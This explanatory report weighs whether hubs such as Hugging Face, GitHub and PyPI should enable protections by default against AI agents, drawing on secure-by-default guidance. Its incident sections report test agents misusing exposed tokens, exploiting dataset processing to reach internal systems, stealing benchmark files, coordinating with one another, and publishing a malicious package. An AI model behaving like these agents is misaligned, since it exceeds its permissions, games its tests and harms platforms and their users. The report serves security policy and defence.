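# Should platforms defend by default against autonomous agents seeking restricted data?

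## What are hubs, restricted data and agents, and what is a default?

A hub is an online platform where many people and organisations publish code, data or AI models for others to download. GitHub is the best-known host of program code. PyPI and npm distribute ready-made packages for the programming languages Python and JavaScript, and Hugging Face hosts AI models and the datasets that people use to train and test them. Most of what hubs hold is open to anyone, but owners keep some of it private or open it only to approved users.

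AI agents now use hubs every day. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal, with little or no human direction of each step. Most agents do ordinary work for the people who start them, but in 2026 some reached data that nobody had given them. The most serious case was in July, when agents being tested at the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. A hub can respond by urging its users to protect themselves better, or by switching protections on for everyone and letting those who object switch them off. Deciding which to do for each protection means choosing a default, the setting that applies when a user does nothing.

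### What hubs store, and for how many

The basic unit on Hugging Face and GitHub is the repository, a folder of files that keeps a record of its past versions. Publishers upload files to it and other users download them, while the hub provides search, documentation pages, discussion and a system of permissions. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the platform hosts over 3 million public models, 1 million public datasets and 2 million "Spaces", which are small apps that often demonstrate a model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that in 2025 the platform reached 13 million users and had some 2 million models and a little over half a million public datasets. The number of datasets has roughly doubled since.

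GitHub is far larger, with more than 180 million users and 630 million software projects in October 2025 by its own count (heise online, *GitHub*, 2025). *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its users and their agents made 17.9 billion pushes over the following year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A push is an upload of one or more changes.

Agents account for much of the recent activity. A pull request is a proposal to change the code in a repository. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's figures for the share that began with an agent's draft, which rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% of 110 million pull requests in September. To explain the rise, GitHub pointed to better models, wider use of agent tools and more work in the cloud. These figures don't measure attempts to read restricted data. They do rule out treating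 every agent as an intruder, because a hub that did so would turn away a large part of its ordinary users' work.

### How a program reaches a private file

A person logs in to a hub with a password and perhaps a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A program usually uses an access token instead, a string that lets it act as a user's account. The user creates the token on the hub and stores it where the program can find it, and the program attaches it to each request. When the program requests a private file, the hub looks up the account behind the token and sends the file if both the account and the token have permission to read it.

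This exchange does not establish who is holding the token. A copy works as well as the original, whether a colleague, a thief or an agent sends it. Every copy works until the token expires or someone revokes (cancels) it.

How much a copied token exposes depends on its scope. Hugging Face offers standard "read" and "write" tokens, as well as "fine-grained" tokens, generally called scoped tokens, whose owner sets permissions resource by resource. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) explains that fine-grained tokens are meant to keep the account's other resources out of reach if a token leaks. If a researcher can read twenty private repositories and wants an agent to work on one, an ordinary read token would give the agent access to all twenty.

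Some programs no longer need a stored token. In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting automated build systems publish to its repositories based on an identity check by the system that runs the job, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The same jobs can read gated repositories that the user has access to. This leaves no long-lived token for anyone to copy, but it suits scheduled jobs on known systems better than an agent on somebody's laptop.

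### What counts as restricted data

Restricted data means anything on a hub that is not open to everyone. The clearest example is a private repository, which only its owner and the people the owner admits can see. A hospital research group might keep patient recordings in one, and Hugging Face mentions licensing and privacy in its documentation as reasons for keeping a dataset private. Anyone else who tries to open the repository gets a "not found" error, as if it did not exist.

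A gated dataset has a public page, but only users who have been granted access can open its files. Researchers often use a gate to share an early version of a dataset before releasing it widely.

An answer key is the set of withheld solutions to a test used to measure AI models. A university team might publish a thousand questions and keep the solutions in a private repository so that no developer can train a model on them. Hugging Face has become a natural place for such tests because, since February 2026, benchmark datasets there can host their own leaderboards. Hugging Face (2026) announced this feature together with a way to show a model's scores on the hub. Even a small answer key is valuable to an agent whose goal is a high score, because using it is the quickest way to get one. Once the answers get out, the test measures very little.

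Access keys are the passwords, tokens and similar strings that open accounts and services. They are an odd case because a key remains restricted even when the file containing it is public. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, a study for the firm Truffle Security, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found working keys, including tokens that let the holder push code into widely installed software. Anyone can obtain such a key by downloading the dataset, without breaking into the hub.

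The last kind of restricted data is the hub's internal data, which consists of its logs, its own code and the credentials its servers use with each other. Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face reached internal credentials through flaws in the system that processes datasets. Users have no setting that protects this data, so only the hub can defend it.

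### How gating works on Hugging Face

A new dataset on Hugging Face has no gate until its author enables access requests in the settings, according to *Gated datasets*, a page of the platform's documentation. After that, visitors can still read the dataset's description, but they cannot list the files, preview the data or download anything until they are granted access.

A further setting determines how the hub handles requests for access. Under automatic approval, the hub lets visitors in as soon as they agree to share some personal information with the author. Under manual approval, the author accepts or rejects each request and can also add users who never asked. Approval is automatic unless the author changes the setting.

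According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, when a gate covers a whole collection of repositories, the author can withdraw anyone's access at any time, in either mode. A user whose request the author has rejected cannot ask again. The author can also download a report on access.

An automatic gate therefore lets in anyone with an account who fills in the form. The author can see who took the files, which may deter some misuse. To choose who gets access, an author must add the gate and then switch it to manual. An author who only adds the gate may well think the data is safer than it is.

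Access requests must also be sent from a browser, according to documentation quoted by a user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Access to gated repositories*. The user adds that they have asked for a way to send requests from a program. The rule slows down simple scripts but is a weaker obstacle to an agent that can operate a browser. Once a repository's author has approved a user, any program with a suitable token from that user, including the user's agent, can fetch the files under the same approval.

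### Three kinds of agent visitor

Agentic traffic is the requests that agents make to a hub, whoever the agents are working for. Hugging Face publishes monthly figures on part of this traffic, leaving out requests that bypass its Python library. Coding agents have made tens of millions of requests through the library. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code made about 24% of the labelled requests and OpenAI's Codex about 20%, while another 38% came from tools with no registered name. The labels are self-declared, with the library detecting which tool is running it and adding the name to the request.

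Even an accurate label names only the tool. Whose wishes the agent is carrying out matters more for access to data, and agents fall into three kinds on that basis.

A *delegated agent* acts for a user, with that user's token and within the task the user set. For example, a linguist with approved access to a gated speech dataset asks a coding agent to train a model on it, and the agent downloads the files. This is legitimate unless the dataset's terms forbid it.

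A *straying agent* goes beyond its task or permissions without being asked to by the person or company running it. Suppose the linguist's agent decides that a second dataset would improve the model. The linguist's token doesn't give access to that dataset, so the agent searches the computer, finds a colleague's token in an old file and uses it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs a much larger case of straying, the July 2026 intrusion.

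An *attacker's agent* does what its operator wants, which is to get data the operator has no right to. A thief with a stolen token might set an agent to copy every private repository that the token gives access to.

All three kinds of agent may look the same to the hub, because each may use a valid token and a common software library to request a file that exists. They differ in the user's instructions, how the agent got the token and what the operator wants, but the hub has little information about these. The same agent can also change from delegated to straying during a run.

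The distinction still matters for policy because the same obstacle affects the three kinds of agent differently. Obstructing a delegated agent has no benefit and causes delays and failed jobs for its user. A straying agent usually has a lab or user who would want it stopped and could help the hub, if the hub can reach them quickly. An attacking agent's operator will study whatever stopped it and try again. A refusal that harmlessly ends a delegated agent's job might also lead a straying agent to look for another way in.

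### Four settings a protection can have

Any protection on a hub can be absent, opt-in, on by default or mandatory. One example is two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

| Setting | What it means | Two-factor login under this setting |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The hub does not offer the protection | A password opens every account, and a cautious user cannot ask for more |
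| Opt-in | The protection is off until the user turns it on | The user finds the option in the settings and enables it |
| On by default | The protection is on until the user turns it off | A new account starts with the second step, and its owner can remove it |
| Mandatory | The protection is on and the user cannot remove it | Nobody logs in without the second step |

Two-factor login was opt-in on Hugging Face in August 2024, but the company's overview from that month lists it among the "Default" security features. There, "default" means that the feature is available to every user for free, and the company urges users in the same overview to turn on as many of the controls as they can. This usage is common but misleading, because an opt-in feature protects only the users who turn it on. Government guidance uses "secure by default" more strictly, for products that come with the important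 protections already on, at no extra charge.

The same protection can be optional for some users of a hub and mandatory for others. Individuals on Hugging Face can choose a scoped token or a broader one, but the owner of an organisation on the Enterprise plan can require members to use scoped tokens for all access to its repositories. Since June 2026, Enterprise organisations can also create service accounts for their automated jobs. These accounts belong to the organisation and work only with scoped tokens.

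Whether a protection is on by default is also separate from how strong it is. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes how the hub scans every file for malware at each upload, without the owner having to ask. When the scanner finds something, the hub displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. In 2024, the hub also searched for leaked keys, emailed the owner about any it had confirmed to be live, and left the owner to cancel them. Both scans cover everyone, but they rely on a person to remove the file or cancel the key, and that person may not see the message that day.

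Protections that are "on by default" differ from "mandatory" ones in who can remove them. A removable default lets users with a good reason do without it, but a thief or an agent with enough power over the account could remove it too. A hub might reasonably let the user switch a protection off only in person, with a fresh login, and never by token.

### The question in full

Whether hubs should defend by default depends on four things, and people who disagree about it are often thinking of different ones.

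People who discuss defaults may have different protections in mind. Blocking an upload that contains a live key interrupts a few users for a minute, whereas requiring manual approval for every gated dataset would create more work for thousands of authors.

They may be worried about different kinds of agent. Scoped tokens limit the damage from all three kinds, because a token for one repository gives whoever holds it access to only that repository. A label that agents attach to themselves helps with delegated agents but not against an attacker who leaves it off.

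Hubs also differ in what they have to protect. PyPI exists to distribute packages to anyone, so its main secrets are its publishers' tokens and its own internal data. Hugging Face has to protect the same kinds of secrets, plus many private and gated files, some of which would be very useful to an agent under test.

In 2024 Hugging Face reserved several of its stronger controls for Enterprise customers, including logs of who changed what and the ability to enforce scoped tokens. If a hub extends such controls to everyone, the burden falls on the hub, its paying customers or the users whose work the controls slow down. The labs whose agents make some of the protections necessary could also bear a share.

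## What have AI agents done to reach data they were not given?

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a detailed account, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' transcripts. Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed other cases in the following months, mostly in less detail.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

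In early July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw, then submit a secret string called a flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards used in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model drove most of the intrusion.

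According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They gained internet access that the test did not allow, shared their findings on an improvised message board, and guessed that Hugging Face might host the test's data and solutions.

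The published accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts.

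Most of the agents had already obtained a correct flag by cheating. They believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had found it in the intended way, and they hoped that records on Hugging Face of other ExploitGym runs would show how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the break-in did not improve scores.

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning at length, so their account of the motive is probably the better one. It also implies that an agent under test might seek a wider range of data, including old test runs, which a research team may guard much less carefully than an answer key.

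### Exposed tokens in May

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task on 13 May that depended on a missing file from a protein database. After searching the public internet, the agent reasoned that the task might have come from Hugging Face. It looked for the file there using a user's token that was already exposed online.

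On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the hub. One agent also set up a small app there to relay web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion.

These were straying agents. The agent in the 13 May case was looking for a protein file, which suggests that an agent need not be trained or tested on hacking to pick up a key it comes across.

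### From 14 keys to the hub's internal systems

The earliest action that Hugging Face could reconstruct took place in the early hours of 9 July. On Friday 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the hub. They were the same kind of credentials that Ayrey's search found. The agent confirmed that the accounts could upload files, then posted the credentials to the message board for the other agents to use.

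Some agents also tried more ordinary methods. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that tried to open their own accounts and requested access to private datasets. One agent proposed sending a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and told it not to send the email without explicit consent.

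On Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to abuse Hugging Face's automatic processing. The site's servers automatically open new datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. A previously unknown flaw in this processing caused a server to return some of its confidential data, including internal credentials. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work and turned to Hugging Face. That afternoon, one of them used a second previously unknown flaw to run its own commands on a server.

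The agents then ran code on 41 of the production workers, the servers that process datasets for the live site. They also collected credentials for other parts of the company's systems. Within 13 hours of first running code on one worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

The agents needed few new flaws to spread this far. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that, after the initial break-in, nearly every step relied on credentials the systems were built to accept or permissions they had already granted. The hub's internal credentials should have been restricted to specific permissions, as scoped tokens are.

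On 12 July the agents began taking private benchmark files. One was a 731 MB file belonging to CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym, which they downloaded from a user's account. They had obtained material the hub uses to sign tokens, so they could make a valid token themselves and get past the file's private setting without the user's password or token.

On 13 July they reached the company's source code. They altered one private repository and opened a draft pull request, which somebody closed before the change became part of any product. The last action Hugging Face recovered took place that afternoon.

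Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the five days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the attack's peak joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

### What the agents took

The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network, code repositories and internal messaging. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

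The agents copied some of the private material into public repositories on the hub, partly in encrypted form. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Agents that steal data can therefore also leak it, even when publishing it is not their goal.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and its published software packages were clean. The losses were small relative to the access the agents had, mostly, it seems, because the agents sought so little. An attacker's agent with the same access could have looked for medical recordings or unreleased models, or tried to alter software that other people install.

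### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It uses AI models to search its security records for unusual activity, and several signals together revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week and reports that the intruder moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The company then used an openly available model to reconstruct the events, after commercial models refused to do this.

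At that point Hugging Face knew that agents had carried out the attack but not who was running them. It couldn't tell whether they used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a model that anybody could download.

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, which OpenAI did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response to the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link that day and announced it publicly on 21 July.

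A week passed between the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face and the discovery of whose agents they were. During that week, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face could not ask the lab to stop them because it didn't know which lab to contact. Hubs need protections that work even when an agent's operator is unknown.

### What Hugging Face repaired

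Hugging Face closed the paths that let uploaded datasets run code. It rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the credentials the agents had taken, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters. It changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

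These repairs cover every user automatically. Hugging Face also recommended that users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

The July list of repairs does not mention keys that users leave in public datasets, although the agents had gained working accounts through 14 such keys. The company may not have known about those keys when it published the list.

### Other cases in 2026

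In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents in the July intrusion had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. On 20 July, OpenAI had also disclosed a separate case. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had paused a model before release because the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

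OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By September it had found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the models connected to the internet.

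In the exercise that involved a hub, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach a fictional company's systems by publishing a malicious Python package that the company would supposedly install. It published the package on the real PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried and failed to get a phone number to register one. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The sign-up check delayed the model, but anyone persistent enough could pass it, and agents can be very persistent.

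Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to enter more of the company's systems.

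PyPI's response is some of the better evidence for automatic protection, since no publisher or user had to report the package. It also shows how little time platforms have to act. Automated programs fetch new packages almost as soon as they appear, so even an hour's delay left room for a serious breach.

The other three incidents did not depend on a hub. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after being unable to abandon its task.

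In July, Anthropic regarded these events as closer to failures of setup, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it put more of the blame on the models, concluding that they had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. The later explanation rests on more work, including experiments in which Anthropic varied the evidence that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model mostly carried on when that evidence was made clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous.

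This behaviour has also occurred without a setup mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October, describes milder cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. For a hub, these cases may be a better guide to everyday problems than the July intrusion, because some came from Anthropic's ordinary internal use.

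Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### How often does this happen?

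These cases are not enough to calculate a reliable rate of break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. But that search missed some runs with internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Only 9.2 million of these showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so dividing four incidents by the full total would greatly understate the risk.

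The rate also depends heavily on the situation. When Anthropic recreated parts of the PyPI case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Most agents that visit a hub have some safeguards and no impossible hacking task to finish, but an attacker's agent may have had every safeguard removed.

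Even the number of incidents is hard to define. The July intrusion is one incident if break-ins are counted, or about 700 if participating agents are counted. The agents were not independent cases, because they shared credentials and encouraged one another.

Victims' records would probably give too low a count of intrusions. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Labs can search their transcripts and publish what they find, but criminals have no reason to. The known cases show that current agents can find and use exposed keys, and that some will do so without being told to. They do not show whether a typical hub faces such attempts every day or a few times a year.

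### Where a hub's settings mattered

At four points in the July intrusion, a different setting at the hub might have stopped the agents or limited the damage. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, directly addresses two of them in its advice to organisations that host or use models on AI platforms. It advises them to treat dataset processing as a main target for attack, and to have serious alerts both block the activity and notify staff.

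The four points differed in importance. Cancelling the 14 exposed keys would have removed the agents' access to existing accounts, but they were already trying to register their own, and any account that could upload a dataset might have been enough. Safer processing of uploads would have blocked the route they used to enter the company's servers. Once they were inside, narrower internal credentials and a faster alert would have mattered most, because they would have kept a break-in on one server from spreading over a weekend.

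| Point | What happened in July 2026 | Setting that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed keys | Fourteen users' working credentials were sitting in a public dataset | Whether the hub blocks or cancels keys that users publish by mistake |
| Upload processing | The hub opened the agents' datasets automatically, and flaws let them run code on 41 workers | What an uploaded file can do on the hub's servers, and what those servers can reach |
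| Breadth of internal credentials | Access to one worker grew into administrator-level access across several clusters within 13 hours | How much of the hub each internal credential opens |
| Speed of alert | The agents moved through internal systems over a weekend | Whether a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day |

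## What does official guidance mean by "secure by default"?

Since 2023, governments have been urging software makers to switch protections on before anything goes wrong. The central document is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in April 2023 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's lead civilian agency for cybersecurity. CISA released a longer edition that October, written with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from twelve other countries. The paper has no legal force. In 2024, CISA followed it with a public pledge for software companies and a set of security levels for code hubs.

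### Design, defaults and three principles

The October edition of *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* defines a product as secure by design if its maker built it to give reasonable protection against intruders trying to reach devices, data or connected systems. A product is secure by default if, as delivered, it resists the most common attacks with no extra steps or charge for the user. The agencies treat secure by default as one part of secure by design.

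A hub needs both secure design and secure defaults. Defaults include the permissions a new token starts with. The July break-in through dataset processing was a failure of design, and better defaults for users would have done little to stop it.

Under the agencies' three principles, makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, practise "radical transparency and accountability", and have senior executives lead the work. The first matters most for defaults, because a company responsible for its customers' security can't excuse a breach by pointing to an option the customer left off. After a breach, the agencies want the maker to explain whether a particular feature would have prevented it and, if so, to consider turning that feature on for everyone at no charge.

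The agencies recommend publishing how many customers use strong login methods and how many hold permissions they never use. A hub could similarly report how many of its users' tokens can write to repositories but are only ever used to read them. That would show how much access a narrower default could remove without disrupting anyone's work.

In places the paper recommends more than secure defaults. The agencies argue that every setting adds to the user's mental load and that "ideally, a setting should not exist", because the maker should build in the safest option. They are less clear on two-factor login for administrators. The recommendation's heading uses the word "mandate", but the text asks only that two-factor login be on by default, with the option to turn it off, which an intruder could also do.

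### Loosening guides

Many products come with a hardening guide, a list of settings customers should change to make the product safer. The agencies think this work should not fall to customers, who may never find the guide, may not understand it, or may lack the staff to follow it. Attackers can also read the guide as a list of weak points.

They would replace it with a "loosening guide". The product starts with its protections on, and the guide explains in plain language which ones a customer might relax and the risk of doing so. On a hub, for example, a new token might give read access to only one repository. The guide would explain that a token with access to every repository saves time when a job uses many of them, but exposes them all if it leaks.

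The agencies also recommend reminders inside the product, which they compare to a car's seat belt chime. An administrator without two-factor login might have to acknowledge the danger at every login, or lose some features until they set it up. Hugging Face's 2024 overview of its security features was closer to a hardening guide, because the company urged users to turn on as many controls as they could.

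### Charging extra for security

The agencies oppose charging extra for security. They want makers to include single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login for many services, and to stop charging for two-factor login. Cloud services should also generate and store security logs at no extra charge, since many customers don't see the value of logs until after an incident.

Some makers reply that few customers ask for these features and that they cost money to maintain. The agencies answer that customers often don't know what the features do, and that every feature costs something to maintain. Companies don't usually charge extra for keeping a service running or keeping data intact, and car makers include seat belts in the price of every car.

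Hugging Face fell short of this standard in 2024, when it offered logs of who changed what only to Enterprise customers. The car comparison works less well for hubs, because every car buyer pays for the car, while most people on Hugging Face pay nothing and PyPI is free. A free service that includes a protection in its basic product still has to find the money for it.

### The Secure by Design pledge

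In May 2024 CISA invited companies to make a public commitment. Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals:

- more use of two-factor login, or stronger forms of it
- fewer default passwords shared across a whole product
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- wider installation of security updates
- a policy that lets outside researchers test products and report flaws without legal threats
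- complete and timely public records of flaws
- better evidence for customers who need to investigate an intrusion

The last goal, on logging, is the most useful against agents that reach restricted data. CISA suggests that the basic version of a product include logs of logins, token creation and access to data, and that cloud services keep these logs for a set period, such as six months, without charge. The goal on two-factor login would help less, because a program with a copied token never has to complete the second step.

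The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, so a commercial hub can sign it. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* included GitHub and GitLab, a similar code host, but not Hugging Face when it listed 267 companies. A security firm's blog post, Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), reports 367 signers in July 2026, up from 68 at the launch. Hugging Face may have signed since the list stood at 267.

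It is hard to tell what the pledge has achieved. CISA neither enforces it nor checks whether companies keep it. Around the middle of 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed reports from only ten companies, including GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Some described real changes to defaults. Snowflake, which stores data for businesses, planned to block password-only logins and automatically disable leaked passwords it found on criminal sites. This resembles a hub cancelling a leaked token without waiting for the owner.

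Six months into CISA's secure-by-design pledge, companies told The Record that they had made significant improvements (*These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*). Jack Cable, then a CISA adviser, told The Record that the pledge had helped companies make small improvements faster. CISA had decided not to remove companies that fell behind. Signers might well have made many of the same changes without the pledge, and companies with good news are more likely to publish a report.

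### The campaign in 2026

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the officials who ran the campaign, left the government in 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the campaign's future was in doubt. CISA's acting director told MeriTalk that the agency's approach would evolve but its commitment to the principles had not changed.

CISA has continued to argue for secure defaults, though with fewer resources. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes an August 2026 review in which CISA again put the responsibility on software makers. The review found that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws belonged to types that have recurred almost every year since 2019. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) describes an agency with shrinking resources and a diminished role. *As the White House touts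 its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was absent from the White House's AI task force in November.

That month, in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) announced a nonprofit to carry on the work. They argue that AI is now finding flaws that have been in software for years. Secure defaults still have official support, but a hub that doesn't adopt them faces little risk of action from CISA.

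### Levels for package repositories

The guidance closest to hubs is *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024), which covers hubs for software packages, such as PyPI and npm. Cable wrote it with Zach Steindler of GitHub for a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. CISA (2024) calls the document's levels voluntary, and later reported that it was working closely with package repositories to encourage them to adopt the principles.

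There are four levels, from 0 to 3, and four tracks. The tracks cover how users prove who they are (authentication), what their accounts and tokens may do (authorisation), the repository's general security, and the command-line tools people use to install packages. A repository can be at a different level on each track, and some requirements don't apply to repositories without user accounts.

**Level 0** means very little security maturity.

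**Level 1** is the minimum every repository should be working towards. The repository verifies email addresses, limits password guessing and supports two-factor login with something stronger than a text message. Publishers can create tokens limited to particular packages, and all tokens begin with a recognisable label so scanning tools can spot them. The repository also has a policy for receiving reports of flaws and takes steps against packages with deceptively similar names. Its installation tool lets users lock in the exact version they want.

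**Level 2** adds a requirement that publishers of critical packages, for instance the top 1% by downloads, use two-factor login. The repository supports login methods that resist phishing, checks passwords against lists of leaked ones, and stops people from taking over accounts through abandoned email domains. It offers separate roles for publishing packages and managing users. It also looks for malware, lets users report suspicious packages, and prevents anyone from replacing a published version with different contents.

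**Level 3** is more of an aspiration, especially for smaller repositories. All publishers must use two-factor login. Automated build systems get short-lived tokens, and the repository gives scanning services a way to report leaked tokens, which it cancels automatically. The repository also supports records of how and where a package was built, keeps a public log of events, and has its own systems regularly reviewed for security.

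Very little of this is a default that users can turn off. Two-factor login is available at level 1, compulsory for some publishers at level 2, and compulsory for all of them at level 3. Scoped tokens only have to be available, so a repository can meet that requirement even if most of its users keep creating broad ones. Requiring two-factor login makes sense for popular packages because an intruder who takes over a publisher's account can harm everyone who installs the package, so the decision to accept that risk shouldn't be the publisher's alone.

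The May and July cases offer a rough test of the levels. Automatic cancellation, at level 3, could have disabled the exposed Hugging Face tokens if a scanner had reported them before the agents found them. The level 3 security reviews cover flaws like those in dataset processing, but might or might not have found them. Malware detection, at level 2, is meant to catch packages like the one Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

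### Where Hugging Face stands

Hugging Face distributes models and datasets rather than ordinary software packages, but the first three tracks suit it reasonably well. The following comparison with some of the main requirements is based on its public documentation.

| Requirement | Track and level | Hugging Face's documentation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support two-factor login | Authentication, 1 | Free to every user in August 2024 | Met |
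| Require it for critical packages | Authentication, 2 | Opt-in in August 2024 | Not met in 2024 |
| Offer scoped tokens | Authorisation, 1 | Available alongside broader "read" and "write" tokens | Met |
| Let build systems work without long-lived tokens | Authorisation, 3 | Available since June 2026 | Met |
| Cancel reported tokens automatically | Authorisation, 3 | In 2024 the hub emailed owners of live keys and left them to cancel | Not met in 2024 |
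| Scan for malware | General, 2 | Every file, at each upload | Met |

On this evidence, Hugging Face was at level 1 for authentication in 2024 and has since met part of level 3 for authorisation. It may also have tightened its login rules since 2024. One level 3 requirement, a record of how a package was built, is hard to apply to datasets. The record can link a package to its source code, but many datasets have no source code.

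A hub could reach level 3 on every track and still leave many restricted files poorly protected. Cable and Steindler focused mainly on people who publish harmful packages or take over legitimate publishers' accounts. They set no level for private repositories or gated datasets, where the danger is that someone reads a file. Scoped tokens and automatic token cancellation help with both problems. Requiring publishers to use two-factor login does less to protect a private answer key from a stolen token.

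### Guidance on AI and agents

The 2023 paper also applies to makers of AI models. The agencies accept that some practices may need to change for AI, but hold that all three principles apply. So a lab that sells an agent should take ownership of its customers' security. This leaves open what the lab owes a hub that its agent visits, because the hub may not be a customer.

Later guidance is more specific about AI. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* for providers of AI systems. In 2025 the European standards body ETSI set baseline security requirements for AI and divided them among developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control permissions for the data an AI system uses. A hub that hosts training data may count as a data custodian. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked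 for public comments on how to develop and deploy AI agents securely.

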